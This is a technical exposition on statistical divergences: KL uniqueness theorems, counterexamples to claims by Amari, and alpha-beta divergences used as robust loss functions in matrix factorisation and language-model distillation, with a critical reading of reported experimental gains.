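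The curvature argument gives no information about the case of two outcomes, because the simplex is then one-dimensional and cannot be curved. Csiszár's theorem does not cover that case either, because it requires at least five outcomes for probability distributions and at least three entries for positive vectors. Jiao and colleagues proved in 2014 that, for two or more outcomes, KL is the only divergence that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence in the probabilities themselves.

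Their proof needs only two outcomes, since a larger set contains distributions that give all the others probability zero. Let p and q be the probabilities of the first outcome, let G be the convex function of the Bregman divergence, and write the f-divergence with the weights from q, as qF(p/q) + (1−q)F((1−p)/(1−q)). Where F is differentiable, equating the two forms and differentiating in p gives

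G′(p) − G′(q) = F′(p/q) − F′((1−p)/(1−q)).

We now set p = xq and let q shrink towards zero. The ratio for the second outcome tends to 1, so the right side tends to F′(x) − F′(1). The left side is the change in G′ between q and xq. The change from multiplying q by 6 is the sum of the changes from multiplying it by 2 and then by 3. So F′(x) − F′(1) turns products into sums, and must be a multiple of log x. Integrating shows that F is a multiple of x log x plus linear terms, which gives KL[p:q] up to a constant factor. Jiao and colleagues use one-sided derivatives, so they don't need to assume at the start that F is differentiable.

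### Why two outcomes are an exception

Jiao and colleagues also corrected a separate claim in the appendix to Amari's 2009 paper, that every decomposable, information-monotone divergence is an f-divergence. Let d(z, y) be the term for one pair of entries. If two outcomes have the same ratio y/z = u, merging them loses nothing, so

d(z_1, uz_1) + d(z_2, uz_2) = d(z_1 + z_2, u(z_1 + z_2)).

For a fixed u, d(z, uz) is therefore proportional to z. If we call the constant of proportionality f(u) and set y = uz, we get d(z, y) = z f(y/z), which is the form of an f-divergence.

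This argument doesn't work when there are only two outcomes. The probabilities sum to 1 in both distributions, so if the two ratios are equal, they must both be 1, and the distributions are the same. The proof in Pardo and Vajda's *About distances of discrete distributions satisfying the data processing theorem* (1997) has the same gap. Apparently nobody had noticed it before, and at least one later paper, by Harremoës and Tishby in 2007, relied on the claim.

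The claim itself is false for two outcomes. The total variation between (p, 1−p) and (q, 1−q) is 2|p − q|, and its square is

4(p − q)² = 2(p − q)² + 2((1−p) − (1−q))².

The right side shows that this divergence is decomposable. It also satisfies the data processing inequality. Suppose a noisy instrument reports outcome 1 with probability a when outcome 1 occurs and with probability b when outcome 2 occurs. The gap between the two distributions becomes (a − b)(p − q), which is no larger in absolute value than p − q. But 4(p − q)² is a Bregman divergence and not a multiple of KL, so it cannot be an f-divergence.

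There are many such examples, because decomposability is a very weak condition when there are two outcomes. Jiao and colleagues showed that a divergence meets it whenever swapping the outcome labels leaves its value unchanged, since we can then assign half of the value to each outcome. Pardo and Vajda's proof of the claim is valid for three or more outcomes. The error does not affect Amari's main theorem, whose proof does not use the claim. Moreover, when the totals are not fixed, even two entries can share a ratio other than 1.

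The hardest result in the 2014 paper does not assume decomposability. A sufficient statistic for two distributions is a summary of the outcome that keeps everything useful for telling them apart, such as one that merges outcomes with the same ratio of probabilities under the two distributions. With three or more outcomes, KL is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that keeps its value when we replace the outcome by a sufficient statistic. Harremoës and Tishby had suggested something similar without a proof.

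To prove it, Jiao and colleagues first use the merger of two outcomes to restrict the convex function to the form

(p_1 + p_2) V(p_1/(p_1 + p_2)) + E(p_1 + p_2),

where V and E can depend on the fourth and later probabilities. Relabelling the outcomes also loses nothing, so they can take the convex function to be symmetric. Exchanging the first and third outcomes then gives a functional equation whose solutions are known to come from Shannon's entropy. The convex function has to be a multiple of Σ p_i log p_i, apart from a constant. With two outcomes, relabelling is the only change that loses nothing, so every symmetric convex function gives a divergence that passes.

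The scoring of forecasts has a similar exception when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities q, and the penalty depends only on the probability q_k given to the outcome k that occurs. Fischer proved in 1972 that with three or more outcomes, announcing the probabilities one believes always minimizes the expected penalty only if the penalty is a multiple of −log q_k plus a constant. If the true probabilities are p, the expected penalty for announcing q then exceeds that for announcing p by a multiple of KL[p:q]. With two outcomes, other penalties also make honest forecasts optimal. One is ½q_k² − q_k, for which the excess is ½(p − q)², where p and q now stand for the probabilities of the first outcome.

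### Amari's conjecture

Applying an increasing function to an f-divergence preserves information monotonicity but usually destroys decomposability. The Rényi divergence is formed this way. At the end of his 2009 paper, Amari conjectured that every information-monotone divergence is such a function of a single f-divergence.

The conjecture is false because we can combine two f-divergences using a function that increases in both. If merging outcomes cannot increase either divergence, it cannot increase the combination. Jiao and colleagues credit Polyanskiy and Verdú with observing that such divergences exist, in *Arimoto channel coding converse and Rényi divergence*, a 2010 conference paper on the limits of reliable communication over noisy channels.

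A simple counterexample is M, the larger of KL[p:q] and KL[q:p]. For p = (0.1, 0.9) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the two KL values are about 0.368 and 0.511, so M is about 0.511, whichever order p and q are in. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to use the pair (p, q) or the swapped pair (q, p), and an observer sees the toss. This gives two distributions over four outcomes, (0.05, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.05, 0.45). Any f-divergence between them is the average of its values for the two pairs, so if M were an f-divergence, it would still be about 0.511. But both KL values are now about 0.439, and so is M, which means M is not an f-divergence.

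No function of a single f-divergence can behave like this. If the observer sees the outcome only with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing, M and every f-divergence are multiplied by λ. So if M were a function of an f-divergence, it would have to be proportional to that f-divergence. But then M would also be an average over the coin toss, and its value for the four outcomes would be 0.511.

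## Alpha-beta divergences as loss functions

A learning algorithm fits a model by minimising a loss function. When the loss is a divergence, z is usually the data and y the model's approximation of them. Information monotonicity is only one property we may want in a loss. Real data contain noise and recording errors, and a loss that is less sensitive to them can give a better fit even if it is not an f-divergence.

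### The alpha-beta family

The beta-divergences are Bregman divergences that statisticians use for this purpose. Their convex function k is a sum of powers, scaled so that k″(z) = z^(b−1) for a single entry. When b is not 0 or −1, the formula is

D[z:y] = Σ [ z_i^(1+b)/(b(1+b)) + y_i^(1+b)/(1+b) − z_i y_i^b/b ].

In their 2010 survey, Cichocki and Amari showed how a change of scale turns alpha-divergences into beta-divergences and back. A year later, Cichocki, Cruces and Amari (2011), in *Generalized Alpha-Beta Divergences and Their Application to Robust Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, joined the two families into one with two parameters. Their alpha-beta divergence, or AB-divergence, is

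D[z:y] = −(1/(ab)) Σ [ z_i^a y_i^b − (a/(a+b)) z_i^(a+b) − (b/(a+b)) y_i^(a+b) ].

When a, b or a + b is zero, the divergence is defined as a limit. Setting a + b = 1 gives the alpha-divergences, with a = (1−α)/2 as before, and setting a = 1 gives the beta-divergences. Swapping a and b has the same effect as swapping z and y.

| (a, b) | Divergence | Effect of doubling every entry of z and y |
|---|---|---|
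| (1, 0) | KL[z:y] | doubles |
| (0, 1) | KL[y:z] | doubles |
| (½, ½) | twice the squared Hellinger distance | doubles |
| (1, 1) | half the squared Euclidean distance | quadruples |
| (1, −1) | Itakura–Saito | no change |
| (0, 0) | ½ Σ (log z_i − log y_i)² | no change |

Every AB-divergence is a Bregman divergence in some representation. If a = 0, the representation is log z_i. Otherwise it is z_i^a, and the AB-divergence equals the beta-divergence with parameter b/a between the lists z_i^a and y_i^a, divided by a². Far fewer AB-divergences are f-divergences. Multiplying both lists by c multiplies an f-divergence by c but an AB-divergence by c^(a+b), so only those with a + b = 1 can be f-divergences, as the uniqueness theorem requires.

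When a + b ≠ 1, the AB-divergence is not information monotone, even for probability distributions. An information-monotone divergence stays the same if we record a fair coin toss after each outcome, as in the argument for the Fisher metric. The coin toss replaces each term of the AB-divergence with two terms whose entries are half as large, which multiplies the divergence by 2^(1−a−b). For example, it halves the squared Euclidean distance and doubles the Itakura–Saito divergence.

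The gamma-divergences, which the 2010 survey also covers, ignore scale altogether. Cichocki and colleagues obtain a general form of them by taking the logarithm of each of the three sums in the AB formula:

(1/(b(a+b))) log Σ z_i^(a+b) + (1/(a(a+b))) log Σ y_i^(a+b) − (1/(ab)) log Σ z_i^a y_i^b.

Multiplying z by one constant and y by another leaves this unchanged. It is zero between a dim and a bright copy of the same picture, so on positive measures it compares only shapes and is not strictly a divergence. For probability distributions, it is a multiple of the Rényi divergence when a + b = 1.

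### Robustness to outliers

At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each model parameter θ is zero. For an AB-divergence this condition is

Σ (∂y_i/∂θ) · y_i^(a+b−1) · L_a(z_i/y_i) = 0, with L_a(x) = (x^a − 1)/a.

The function L_a is a deformed logarithm, which becomes the ordinary logarithm at a = 0. It determines how strongly an entry influences the fit when the data and the model differ by a given ratio. If a recording error makes an entry 100 times larger than the model's value, L_a is 99 at a = 1, 4.6 at a = 0 and 0.99 at a = −1. If the error makes the entry 100 times smaller, the three values are −0.99, −4.6 and −99. A low a therefore reduces the effect of spikes but increases the effect of dropouts.

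The other factor, y_i^(a+b−1), is a weight. When a + b is above 1, it reduces the influence of entries for which the model's value is small. This helps when we fit a probability distribution to data with outliers, because outliers have low probability under the model. In clean data, however, rare observations are informative, and discounting them makes the estimates less precise. Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones studied this trade-off for the beta-divergences in 1998.

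By this standard the squared Euclidean distance is more robust than KL, even though least squares is known to be sensitive to outliers. The weight helps only where the model's value is small. If the model's value is 1 and the recorded value is 100, the weight is 1 and the pull is 99 for every beta-divergence. Protecting against this kind of error requires adjusting the parameter a.

### Separating mixed signals

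Cichocki and colleagues designed the alpha-beta divergences for nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of nonnegative data by the product of two smaller nonnegative tables. If each row of the data is a recording of the same few sources, one factor contains the sources and the other contains the strength of each source in each recording.

Their algorithm updates the two factors in turn, multiplying each entry by a weighted average of the ratios z_i/y_i that the entry affects. The average is arithmetic at a = 1, geometric at a = 0 and harmonic at a = −1. For the ratios 1, 1 and 100 with equal weights, these averages are 34, 4.6 and 1.5, so a single large ratio changes the update much less when a is low. If b is between 1 and 1 − a, no update can increase the loss. For other values of b, this guarantee requires smaller steps.

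The 2011 experiments used three synthetic sources of 250 samples each, mixed at random into 25 recordings. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 dB, so the signal had 100 times the power of the noise on the scale where the noise was added. After ten preliminary iterations, the algorithm ran for 250 iterations for each of many pairs (a, b). The table gives the best results, in decibels, for the reconstructed recordings and the recovered sources.

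| Noise | Best pair for recordings | Result | Best pair for sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | near (0, 0) | 26.7 | near (−1, 1) | 18.0 |
| Additive | (0.8, 0.7) | 31.1 | near (−0.2, 0.8) | 17.7 |
| Strongest on small values | (0.9, 4.0) | 22.6 | (0.5, 1.7) | 16.1 |

Theory predicts the first two pairs for the recordings. If the noise is Gaussian after we apply L_c to every entry, minimising the AB-divergence with a = b = c is maximum likelihood estimation. Multiplicative noise has c = 0 and additive noise has c = 1. The third kind of noise had c = 3, but the best pair was far from (3, 3). In that experiment, 11% of the entries had to be corrected to keep them positive, so the noise was no longer close to Gaussian.

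Two further tests used spikes that occurred with probability 0.1. Large positive values of a worked better with downward spikes, and negative values worked better with upward spikes, which is consistent with the values of L_a.

These experiments show that the best loss depends on the noise, but they do not give a way to choose it. The researchers found the best pairs of a and b by comparing each result with the true sources, which a user would not have. A user could not choose a pair by comparing loss values instead, because changing a and b changes the scale of the loss. The pair that best reconstructed the recordings also differed from the one that best recovered the sources. Since all the signals were synthetic and each run used a single random starting point, the figures are not estimates of performance on real recordings.

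### Distilling language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Let z be the teacher's probabilities and y the student's. The standard loss is KL[z:y], or forward KL, and the main alternative is reverse KL, KL[y:z]. Forward KL tends to spread the student's probability over everything the teacher might produce, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on a few likely tokens.

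Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ABKD*, used the AB-divergence to find a compromise. A student computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. One training step changes the score of token i in proportion to

g_i − y_i Σ g_k, where g_i = y_i^b (z_i^a − y_i^a)/a.

The parameter a determines how the loss measures an error, and lowering it gives more weight to errors between small probabilities. The factor y_i^b gives more weight to tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. Suppose the teacher gives one token probability 0.8 and another 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 and 0.001. Under forward KL, g is 3 times as large for the first token as for the second. Under reverse KL it is 51 times as large, and with (a, b) = (0.2, 0.7), the values Wang and colleagues used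 for language models, it is about 18 times as large.

Their main test distilled GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, into a version with 0.1 billion, using 14,000 instructions and responses. They scored the student on five sets of instructions with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. Averaged over the five sets, the student scored 17.1 when trained with forward KL, 20.2 with reverse KL and 22.2 with the AB-divergence.

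The f-divergences alone provide most of this gain. The best alpha-divergence averaged 21.3, compared with 18.9 for the best beta-divergence. The pair (0.2, 0.7) is also close to the line a + b = 1, which contains the alpha-divergences. In a separate test on eleven image datasets, Wang and colleagues chose a and b for each dataset, and seven of the chosen pairs are exactly on that line. The second parameter therefore helps in the language test, but less than the comparison with KL suggests.

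### Alpha-integration and mixed targets

In 2007 Amari had used alpha-divergences to combine several models into one, which he called alpha-integration. The combined model r is the unique distribution that minimises the weighted sum of D_α[p:r] over the models p. As before, we find it by averaging in the flat coordinates, which are powers or logarithms of the probabilities, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, this average is the arithmetic mean at α = −1, the geometric mean at α = 1 and the harmonic mean at α = 3. Powers and logarithms are the only scales for which multiplying all the inputs by a constant multiplies the mean by that constant.

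Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AMiD*, applied alpha-integration to distillation. They use it to mix the teacher and the student, then train the student by minimising a divergence between the teacher and the mixture. Any divergence can be used, and the loss is still zero only when the student matches the teacher.

The mixture avoids extreme ratios. Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.5, the student gives it 0.0001, and the teacher has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture. The ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is 5,000. Before rescaling, the mixture's probability is about 0.0002 at α = 1, 0.05 at α = −1 and 0.23 at α = −5. The ratio of the teacher's probability to the mixture's is then about 2,100, 10 and 2, respectively.

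Shin and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with their own code and added text the student had generated to the training data. The table compares their average scores with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a fixed set of texts.

| Loss | Wang and colleagues | Shin and colleagues, no mixture | Shin and colleagues, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 17.1 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.2 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
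| AB-divergence at (0.2, 0.7) | 22.2 | 21.8 | 23.4 |

With a well-chosen mixture, even forward KL does better than the AB-divergence alone. The teacher's average is 23.3, so a higher score near the top of the table does not imply a closer match to the teacher. The gains were smaller on some newer models. When Gemma 7B was distilled into Gemma 2B, the best mixture raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.3% to 24.9%, while the arithmetic mixture, α = −1, reduced accuracy to zero.

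### Whether the gains survive tuning

A loss with two adjustable parameters has an advantage over one with none if we report only its best result. For a fair comparison, we would give each loss the same number of trials and choose between them on separate validation data.

The AB-divergence's advantage over forward KL looks secure, since it is more than four points in both studies, but its advantage over reverse KL falls from 2.0 points in the first study to 0.3 in the second. In the second study, reverse KL also had the slightly higher validation score, 28.85 against 28.61, so someone choosing on validation data would have picked it. The change in training text may explain part of the drop. But when Shin and colleagues trained on fixed texts with the same a and b, the AB-divergence averaged only 19.3, 2.9 points below the original result. Differences between the two implementations are therefore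 larger than the advantage over reverse KL.

The choice of α has a similar problem. Selecting it by validation score correctly gives α = −5, the lowest value tried, for forward KL and the AB-divergence. For reverse KL, it gives α = −1, which averages 20.8 on the five test sets, below the 21.5 for reverse KL with no mixture.

### Effects on entropy

A loss can also change how varied a student's text is. The entropy of the next-token probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible and low when the model nearly always picks the same one. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved that forward KL makes the student's entropy higher than the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains:

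H(y) = H(z) + KL[z:y],

where H is the entropy and each quantity is an average over the contexts in the training data. The result holds when training has reached a local optimum and the student's last layer is linear, followed by softmax.

This is a case of the generalised Pythagorean theorem. Scaling all the student's scores by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 0 moves y along a dual geodesic to the uniform distribution u. At an optimum, a small move along this path cannot reduce the loss, so the path meets the geodesic from z to y at a right angle, and KL[z:u] = KL[z:y] + KL[y:u]. The divergence of any distribution from the uniform one over n tokens is log n minus its entropy, so KL[z:y] equals the entropy of y minus the entropy of z.

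Reverse KL has no such rule. In simulations, it usually lowered the student's entropy but raised it when the student was too small for the task or the teacher's probabilities were very spread out. Zucchet and Linderman also distilled each of three Qwen3 models into a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher, with one run per setting. Whether the training text came from the teacher or the student mattered two to three times less than the choice between forward and reverse KL.

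They tested the two KL divergences and mixtures of them, but not the AB-divergence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, though, lowering b raised the student's entropy and made its text more varied. Tuning b may therefore work partly by changing the entropy, in which case the best b would depend on how much a task benefits from variety.

When the student is close to the teacher, all smooth f-divergences give nearly the same training steps, because they share the Fisher metric. The AB-divergence behaves differently when a + b ≠ 1. For a small difference dz it is about ½ Σ z_i^(a+b−2) dz_i², so near the teacher it depends on a and b only through their sum. At a + b = 0.9, an error on a token with probability 0.001 counts about twice as much as under KL.

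### A limit on what the loss can do

In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps instead of from left to right. Forward KL was too weak with a teacher of 110 million parameters, so they replaced it with the AB-divergence, but they kept forward KL for a teacher of 7 billion parameters.

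They measured quality by perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well. With the smaller teacher, training with forward KL gave the student a perplexity of 122, and their full method reduced this to 24.75, below the teacher's 27.04. The full method also trains on the student's own partly completed texts and gives less weight to tokens about which the teacher is uncertain, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the AB-divergence. Low perplexity is also an imperfect measure of quality, because repetitive text can have it too.

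The training texts matter because a divergence compares the two models only on the inputs we give it. Sun and colleagues constructed a student that matches its teacher perfectly on every partly masked text in training but still generates almost entirely wrong text. When it fills in several tokens at once, it chooses them independently, which produces combinations that never occurred in training. Every divergence is zero on these training texts, so no choice of a and b can correct the student.
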